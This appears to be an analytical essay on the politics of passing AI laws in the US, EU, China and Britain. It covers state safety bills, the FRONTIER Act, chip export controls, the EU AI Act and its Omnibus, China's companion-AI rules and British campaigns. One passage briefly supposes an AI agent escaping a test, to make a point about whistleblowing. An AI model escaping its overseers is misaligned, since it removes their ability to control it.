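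Meanwhile, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most dealt with narrower subjects than frontier models, but the bills in the table below were aimed at the largest developers.

| Bill | Main duties | Who supported it in the legislature | Outcome |
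|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, outside audits, liability for severe harm | Mostly Democrats | Vetoed by a Democratic governor |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Mostly Democrats | Law since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Both parties | Law, after the governor weakened it |
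| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Published safety and child protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | A House committee, without dissent | Failed after a White House letter |

Democrats hold large enough majorities in California to pass bills without any Republican votes. SB 1047 passed the state Assembly by roughly three to one, but Democrats outside the legislature were divided over it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice. The next year the bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and new liability, and Newsom signed it.

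New York's RAISE Act passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, with nearly all Republicans in favour. Its original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, insisted on removing that ban and bringing the act closer to California's law. She signed it in December, little more than a week after Trump's order, which evidently did not deter her but may have made a milder law look safer.

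Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google, wrote Utah's HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes duties much like those in SB 53, which Democrats wrote in California. HB 286 would have covered developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, a threshold that only very large models exceed. The heaviest duties would have fallen on companies earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days.

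On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which never passed the Senate. Fiefia now says that he withdrew it and will reintroduce it in 2027, according to Keith. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Primary voters had many reasons to choose between them, so the result does not prove that they wanted AI rules, but it suggests that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI without losing his party's voters.

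In each of these states the majority party could have passed a law without opposition votes. A governor or the White House, from the same party, stopped or weakened the bills. SB 53 would have passed with Democratic votes alone, and frontier developers now have to obey it, which counts against the strong version of the dependence claim.

It is unclear how much SB 53 changes what developers do, since the largest of them already published safety frameworks. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer chooses most of the content. It can also loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could still revoke a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The duty to report incidents is harder to avoid, and an employee who exposes a breach now has some legal protection.

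### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the most developed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have written the federal testing centre into law, made frontier developers prepare risk plans before releasing models, and blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Two weeks later 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year block. They expected technology companies to use the block in court to challenge a wide range of state measures.

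Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bill. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It used the same 10²⁶ threshold as Utah's bill. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for openness about risks, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still pass laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to the June draft's treatment of state laws but now supported the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

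Openness about risks and incident reporting are also the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and HB 286. So under the FRONTIER Act, developers would accept federal rules in exchange for not facing different ones in every state. Republicans who wanted light regulation and Democrats who wanted some regulation could both gain from this. In September the bill was still pending in two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

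On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

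Her reasoning is easy to follow, since the July text was a compromise for a House that Republicans controlled, and from January a bill can pass the House without them. But the industry cared most about uniform rules, and floor preemption takes away much of what it would have gained. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim and that the real question was whether the country had one approach or many. His group claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure deserves little weight. The complaint about inconsistent rules is more reasonable, especially for small companies, though the FRONTIER Act covers only the largest developers.

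Floor preemption also requires courts to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which can be hard. For example, federal law might require developers to report ten kinds of incident within 30 days, while a state requires reports on only five kinds but within three days. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests avoiding much of this difficulty by putting the strongest state protections into the federal law. Companies would then have a common standard, though probably a stricter one than they want.

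### Three other coalitions

In September 2026 Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Klobuchar and Thune had introduced an earlier bill in 2023 that would have required companies to assess the risks of their most important AI systems and certify that they met federal standards. A Senate committee approved it in 2024, but it expired without a vote of the full Senate.

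This group is attractive because it includes Thune, who controls the Senate's floor time until January, and Cruz, who chairs the committee that handles most technology bills. Even in the minority, a Republican leader who endorses a bill can bring many colleagues along, which fits Curry and Lee's finding about minority leaders. Winning the group's support would probably require a milder bill, since Cruz led the Senate's attempt to block state laws.

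Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter bill in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Like the FRONTIER Act, it has lead sponsors from both parties, but Hawley is among the Republicans most hostile to technology companies, so his support is weak evidence of how his colleagues would vote.

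The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Greg Casar want is the proposal least designed to attract Republicans, and it has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump. Curry and Lee describe bills of this type as messages to voters and see some value in them because they clarify the difference between the parties. Such bills can also make a testing requirement look moderate. But supporters risk leading Republicans to associate all AI safety bills with Sanders, much as Republican voters came to associate climate policy with Democrats.

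### Chip exports in the defence bill

The costly AI rules that Congress has come closest to passing are about chips. In the 2025 negotiations over the defence bill, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers first. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in December 2026 House and Senate leaders agreed to put three export measures into the new bill. Republican Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December.

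The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It is also meant to keep Chinese companies from renting such chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators softened one part of the bill, so that suppliers would need permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

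In early December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The bill looked likely to pass, because Congress has passed one every year for decades.

Support for export limits was broad well before then. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act in January by 42 votes to 2. That version would have given Congress 30 days to block individual export licences. However, the defence bill that the House passed later in the year contained no comparable provision.

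A scandal at Nvidia seems to have been decisive. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. Lau and colleagues say the reinstatement strengthened the push for export limits, and both the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding them to the bill.

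The measures had wide support but waited for months with little public attention, and they advanced when the subject became a national story. That fits poorly with the theory that legislation does best out of public view. Private negotiation still mattered, because committee leaders used it to settle the details before attaching the measures to a bill that nobody wanted to defeat. The industry won a concession on servicing machines in those negotiations.

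The chip measures also had advantages that a safety law would lack. Trump has repeatedly said China should not have Blackwell chips, so supporters did not have to defeat him on the main point. Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. Members could also present the limits as a way to beat China, while opponents of safety testing say testing would help China win.

### The votes available from January 2027

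A recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th House seat on 3 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). CNA reports that Republicans are favoured to win both Louisiana House runoffs on 12 December, which would give them 175 representatives. They will have 44 senators.

If every Democrat voted in favour, ending a filibuster would take four Republican senators, or one in 11. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, or a quarter of them, and 30 Republican representatives, or about one in six. Each Democrat who defected would add one to the number of Republicans needed in that chamber.

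Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the senators who vote, so if ten Republicans stayed away, 60 votes out of 90 would be enough and Democrats would need only four Republicans. Ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, so a Republican who stays away helps the filibuster as much as one voting against ending it.

The NOTUS ratings of members give a rough idea of whether these votes exist. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans it rated were critical of AI. The same share of Republicans in the new Congress would be at most six senators and 26 representatives, enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto. Adding the Republicans with mixed views would make about 13 senators and 52 representatives, enough for both. But the ratings covered only about half of the old Congress, and a Republican who wants to protect children from chatbots may have no interest in testing frontier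 models. The bill would also have to keep nearly all the Democrats, including those who want a ban and those who worry about losing AI investment.

A bill that Trump would sign needs far fewer Republican votes than one he would veto. He has asked for a single national standard, and the companies that signed his accord in September accepted that its steps might become law. A bill that turned the accord into law and overrode some state rules might therefore need only four Republican senators. If Democrats insist on floor preemption and Trump vetoes the bill, they would need seven more senators and 30 representatives to override him. Democrats could also wait for a new president in January 2029 and rely on state laws until then.

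## The European Union, China and Britain

Democrats in Washington may have to wait until 2029 for the AI law they want because of a Senate rule and a president's veto. Lawmakers in Brussels, Beijing and London face neither obstacle, so their actions help to distinguish the requirements of governing AI from those of American procedure.

### How the European Union agreed the AI Act

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act then needed approval from the European Parliament, which voters elect, and from the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. A law of this kind passes the Council if at least 15 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. In practice, negotiators from the three institutions agree on a common text before the final votes, in closed meetings called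 trilogues.

The Commission's draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were working on the draft, and Parliament added rules for general-purpose models. Parliament also wanted a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance, such as live facial recognition. It passed its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

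The governments wanted exceptions for the police. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, asking instead for codes of conduct. Those three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. The last trilogue, that December, took 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The police got exceptions, and Parliament kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with the heaviest rules applying only to the most powerful models. French and German resistance continued into the new year, but all 27 governments approved the Act in February, as Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reports.

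The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. HowTheyVote's *Artificial Intelligence Act* breaks the result down by political group. The centre-right, the Socialists and the liberals supplied 362 votes, enough to pass the Act on their own. Another 161 came from the Greens, most members of two groups further to the right, and others. The Left was the only group in which most members voted against.

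The AI Act's broad majority is weak evidence for the strong version of the dependence claim, that effective governance needs a broad coalition, because almost every EU law passes with one. No group in the European Parliament holds much more than a quarter of the seats, and no government falls when a bill fails, so members build a new majority for each law. Without narrowly passed EU laws for comparison, we can't tell whether broad support made the AI Act work any better.

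The breadth also came with exemptions. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained that they allowed "the most nefarious kind of AI", according to IAPP's *European Parliament approves landmark AI Act, looks ahead to implementation*.

### What legislators left to others

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but does not say how accurate. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards. A company does not have to follow them, but if it does, the law presumes that it has met the corresponding requirements. National standards bodies run both organisations, and many of the people who draft the standards work for companies that can spare them. Some of their decisions are not purely technical. Deciding how often hiring software may wrongly reject older applicants is partly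 a judgement about fairness, and Jasanoff warns about this sort of choice.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can use to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code, but the legal duties still apply to it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. The Act delegates power in the way that defenders of expert agencies recommend, except that the AI Office isn't independent of the Commission.

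### The Omnibus as a test of durability

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and reached a deal with the governments on 7 May. The final vote, on 16 June, was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

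Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, AI in machinery now has to meet only the safety rules for machinery, and some exemptions for small companies also cover slightly larger ones. But the Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

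The table compares the two final votes, using the figures above and those in HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Political group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
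| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy in 2024; Patriots for Europe, which most of its parties joined, in 2026 | 41–1–11 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (founded 2024) | – | 0–0–22 |
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Non-attached members | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
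| All | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

The broad majority that passed the law delayed its high-risk duties less than two and a half years later, before anyone had to comply with them. The groups in that majority had not lost power, which counts further against the expectation that broad support would protect the law.

The abstentions are hard to interpret. Of the 174, 135 came from the three groups furthest to the right, but these groups were not necessarily defending the Act. Pisonero Hernàndez reports in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* that the Conservatives had proposed to exempt research and testing before a product goes on sale and to narrow the definition of high risk. The Patriots wanted to reject the deal altogether. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that most of the French Socialists and liberals also abstained. Some of them may have thought that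 the delay went too far.

Patashnik's account of why reforms last fits this case fairly well. Few auditors or companies have a reason to defend duties that have not started. The first bans had applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Omnibus left both largely unchanged. But those rules also affect fewer companies, which may be the simpler explanation.

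The missing standards were a problem, since companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out, but they were not the only reason for the delay. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Because the Act delegated the standards, opponents of the duties had a respectable argument for postponing them. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who helped steer the Omnibus through Parliament, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her liberal counterpart, Michael McNamara, said the Omnibus preserved the Act's architecture, which will be true only if the new dates hold. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates, so postponing them again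 would require another law.

### How China makes rules without competing parties

Chinese regulators do not have to win votes from an opposition, and agencies can issue binding rules without a vote of the national legislature. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced how they do this in a series of papers that began with *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). First, a problem usually becomes visible, often through a scandal or a press campaign. The Communist Party's priorities then rule out some responses. Scholars, think tanks and companies debate the remaining remedies, and the agencies bargain over a text, publish a draft for comment and revise it.

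People outside government can influence Chinese regulation. In 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms gave riders so little time that they ran red lights, and the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfakes", and the regulator used Tencent's term in the title of its 2022 rules.

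The rules on human-like AI services went through this process the fastest. They cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and offer emotional companionship. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft on 27 December 2025. The draft caused "heated discussion" among people who work on AI in China, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The comment period closed after about a month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim measures for the administration of humanised interactive services*. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued the final rules with the economic planning commission, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The final version excluded customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jack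 Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026).

China's rules took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft. The EU's high-risk duties will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them, but the AI Act covers far more than China's rules. California's law on companion chatbots is a fairer comparison. It took effect about 11 months after its introduction in January 2025, following public hearings and recorded votes.

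Companies appear to have taken the Chinese rules seriously. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents ahead of the rules. If so, the rules are effective, and the strong version of the dependence claim does not hold for every country.

China's agencies bargain with each other. The industry ministry wants Chinese AI companies to grow, while the police ministry cares more about control, and both had to accept the same text. Defenders of the claim could call this a coalition. But if any agreement between officials with different aims counts as a coalition, hardly any rule could be made without one, and the claim no longer has anything to do with parties.

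China's delivery riders got their protections without an election, which counts against the view of campaigners who think only open party conflict makes rulers respond to the public. But the Party decides which complaints the press may pursue, and the riders' anger threatened it much less than a call for free unions would have.

China is a counterexample to both claims, that binding rules always need a cross-party coalition and that they always need party competition. This does not help an American legislator much. Party leaders in Beijing can do without a coalition because no rival can block their rules or repeal them after an election. Where parties compete in elections, rivals can do both, and a coalition is partly a way of coping with them.

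The rules are also a fairly easy test. The draft did not apply to AI that companies use only internally, according to Geopolitechs, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that a developer never released. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the aim was to promote the industry's "sound development" as well as to regulate it. Nobody has yet seen whether the same agencies would hold back a frontier model that the leadership wanted in order to catch up with the United States.

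### What the speed costs

The legal scholar Angela Zhang is less impressed by the speed of Chinese regulators, arguing in *High Wire* (2024) that they swing between doing too little and doing too much. In her account, agencies leave an industry alone while the leadership wants growth, compete to look tough when the leadership turns against it, and ease off only after the damage is obvious. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Penalties for other internet companies followed, and technology shares lost more than $1 trillion. By 2022 the economy was slowing and officials were promising to support the same companies.

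Zhang attributes these swings to the concentration of power at the top. Officials hesitate to send bad news upwards, and few people outside the government can warn the leadership early about its mistakes. For AI, this lack of warning may matter more than the swings themselves. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness. A Chinese engineer who saw an AI agent escape from a test would have reason to fear similar treatment, and could not take the story to an opposition legislator or an independent newspaper. American developers would probably also prefer to keep such incidents quiet, but their employees have resigned and spoken in public, and senators have opened inquiries.

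Outsiders also can't easily check whether the rules on companionship work. Just Security recommends that the United States learn from them and treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults as well as children. That may be a good idea, but the case would be stronger if independent researchers could measure whether Chinese users had become less dependent.

### Britain's missing bill

A British government with a secure majority can act almost as freely as this, and voters can still remove it. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. By convention, the House of Lords doesn't block what a governing party promised in its manifesto. Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*. In that month's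 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

About 20 months later there had been "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill either, an omission that Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls conspicuous. After Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September still listed no bill on frontier AI.

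Backbench support was growing meanwhile. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, began contacting British politicians in December 2024. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, which warns of extinction and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Ninety-three sat in the Commons or Lords and the rest in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from a post, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), which discloses that its authors belong to a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff. About three people did most of the outreach, and nearly half of the politicians who met them and did not already support the campaign then signed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru supporters, including a former Conservative minister for AI.

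On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the authorities. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

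### Who controls the timetable

The Commons gives government business priority on most days. Backbenchers' own bills get 13 Fridays in a session, with priority for members who win a ballot. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a short speech for a new law but puts the bill behind those of the ballot winners. His bill's next debate was scheduled for Friday 13 November, but that did not guarantee a debate or a vote. If the House doesn't reach a bill before the day's business ends, one member can stop it by shouting "object". Even when a bill is debated, opponents can talk until time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. ControlAI's signatories in May included only about 46 MPs, too few to force a vote even if all of them had given up a Friday in their constituencies to attend.

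The embryo bill of 1990 got its vote because ministers provided parliamentary time. British campaigners need the government's support, and the industry has better access to ministers. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers, who were the easiest to meet but had the least power over the parliamentary timetable.

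An earlier British campaign did turn MPs' signatures into a government bill. Friends of the Earth began asking for a climate law in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the launch. MPs risk little by signing a motion, and less than they would by signing a statement about human extinction. Party competition also helped the campaign. David Cameron, the new leader of the opposition, was courting green voters and backed the demand, so Labour risked losing credit for the idea. No leader of a large British party has yet put similar pressure on Labour over frontier AI.

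Ministers may have had their own reasons to wait. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames "competing priorities". The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed its bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Most frontier developers are American, so a strict British law might also deter investment while covering little of the training it was meant to control.

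The British case is awkward for the dependence claim. Labour could have legislated without any other party's votes, whereas the strong version of the claim holds that Labour's votes alone would not have been enough. Support from several parties did exist, but it produced no law. A bill needed only the party that controlled Parliament's time, and that party didn't want to use that time for one.

### Movement in the autumn

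By October the government's language had changed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, pointed out that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

In November a cross-party Commons select committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's plan, in which ministers would decide how much risk to accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could pause training or block a release. This resembles the division of labour that Tucker's conditions suggest. The committee can embarrass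 the government but cannot allocate Commons time to its own proposals.

Burnham went further than his ministers on 30 November. He told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human involvement, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions another £500 million for testing and cyber defences. The only legislation in that announcement is a cyber security bill that mainly covers essential services, data centres and their suppliers. In March, Sobel and 11 other MPs had tried to amend the bill to include an emergency power to shut down AI systems, but the government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While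 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Burnham's main proposal is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to keep humans in control of AI. He wants members of the G20 group of large economies to sign it in November 2027, during Britain's year as chair. The G20 works by consensus, so he will need Trump's agreement, whereas a British law would need only the votes of Labour's own MPs.

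## What happens when people stay out of politics

Labour's MPs have the votes to pass a British AI law, but few will push for one unless somebody gives them a reason. Experts can explain the danger to them, and voters can punish them for ignoring it, but many people in both groups stay out of politics. When experts stay out, legislators have to get their information from the industry, and without pressure from voters they have less reason to act on what they know.

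### Neutrality and party loyalty

Experts who stay out of politics may be protecting a reputation for neutrality. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer the researcher Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans, telling some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

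Arguing for a policy seems to damage credibility less than endorsing a candidate does. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by an invented climate scientist, who either reported a finding or also called for action. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one that called for more nuclear power stations.

By that evidence, an AI researcher could support compulsory testing without losing much credibility. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly accepts that AI safety is political and asks only that campaigners keep quiet about unrelated subjects. It compares those who don't to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would make people wonder how worried she really was. One reader objected that the left already wants to restrain AI companies, and that safety-minded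 engineers who avoided the left ended up working for those companies.

In his 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky advised people who want to make a point about science or reasoning to avoid current politics, and to use Louis XVI if they needed a political example. He criticised a textbook problem that used Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker, to illustrate conflicting rules about who is a pacifist. A Republican student might take offence and stop thinking about the logic. People often cite the essay's title as a reason to avoid politics altogether, but Yudkowsky called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality".

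He worried that people treat arguments like soldiers. Once they have chosen a side, they defend everything said for it, because admitting that one argument is bad feels like helping the enemy. Dan Kahan and colleagues found something like this in an experiment with 1,111 Americans, who had to work out from a table of results whether a treatment had succeeded. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When the same numbers were about gun control, they did much better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to replicate the finding about skill with numbers have had mixed results, but there is plenty of other evidence that loyalty distorts judgement.

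People who test AI models have a good reason to keep away from party campaigns, since they might start judging a test by which party likes the result. This is a weaker reason for every expert to stay away, because legislators will argue about AI whether or not experts join in, and they will have worse information if none do.

### The value of one vote

Citizens have a different excuse for staying out of politics, since one vote almost never decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in a few closely fought states.

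Voting is worthwhile if pB is greater than c, where p is the chance that a vote decides the election, B is the benefit of the better candidate winning, and c is the cost of voting. If you count only your own benefit, and the better candidate is worth $100 to you, pB is far less than a cent, which is less than the cost of voting. But if you also care about other people, and the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, B is $34 billion and an average vote is worth about $570.

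That assumes you know who the better candidate is. If you are only 55% sure, you have a 45% chance of helping the wrong one, and the value falls to about $57. So a voter who knows little about AI has some reason to abstain on that issue, or to learn more first. A single vote is also much more likely to decide a small election. In 2017 a race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie, and officials broke it by drawing a name from a bowl, which gave Republicans control of the chamber.

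The absence of a whole group from politics can matter even if one person's absence hardly does. Anthony Fowler studied what happened when Australian states made voting compulsory in the early twentieth century. Turnout rose by about 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's share of the vote rose by 7 to 10 points. The people who had stayed home evidently wanted something different from those who had voted.

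The calculation also leaves out other kinds of participation. A reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommended an eight-minute phone call to your representative. If a quarter of the 10,000 people in one online AI safety community are American and each of them called, the average House office would get about six calls. Nobody has shown that six calls change a vote, but they take little time to make.

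### Why the firm organises and the households don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often lose to small ones even when the large group has more at stake. Suppose a weak rule on AI is worth $1 billion to one firm and costs each of 130 million households $20. The rule does more harm than good, because the households lose $2.6 billion in total.

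Now suppose that either side could be sure of winning with a $50 million campaign, and that each dollar adds equally to its chances. Every $20 the firm spends brings it an expected gain of $400. A household that gives $20 can expect to get back less than a thousandth of a cent. The households could fund the whole campaign by giving 39 cents each, but each does better by letting the others pay, because if they win, it avoids the rule's $20 cost whether or not it contributed. So only the firm organises. Even households that understand the rule perfectly well may have no selfish reason to contribute.

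Olson thought large groups could get people to contribute by compelling them to join, as some unions did, or by giving members something that outsiders can't have. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, offers its members discounts on insurance and travel. His critics point out that millions of people give money to environmental groups and get almost nothing in return, apparently because they care about the cause. A few rich donors can also pay for a campaign that benefits everybody.

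### What the AI money bought in 2026

Olson's theory predicts that AI companies would organise for the 2026 midterms and that the public would not. Two networks of political committees dominated the spending. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and Public First wanted stricter ones. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

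| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |
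| The Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

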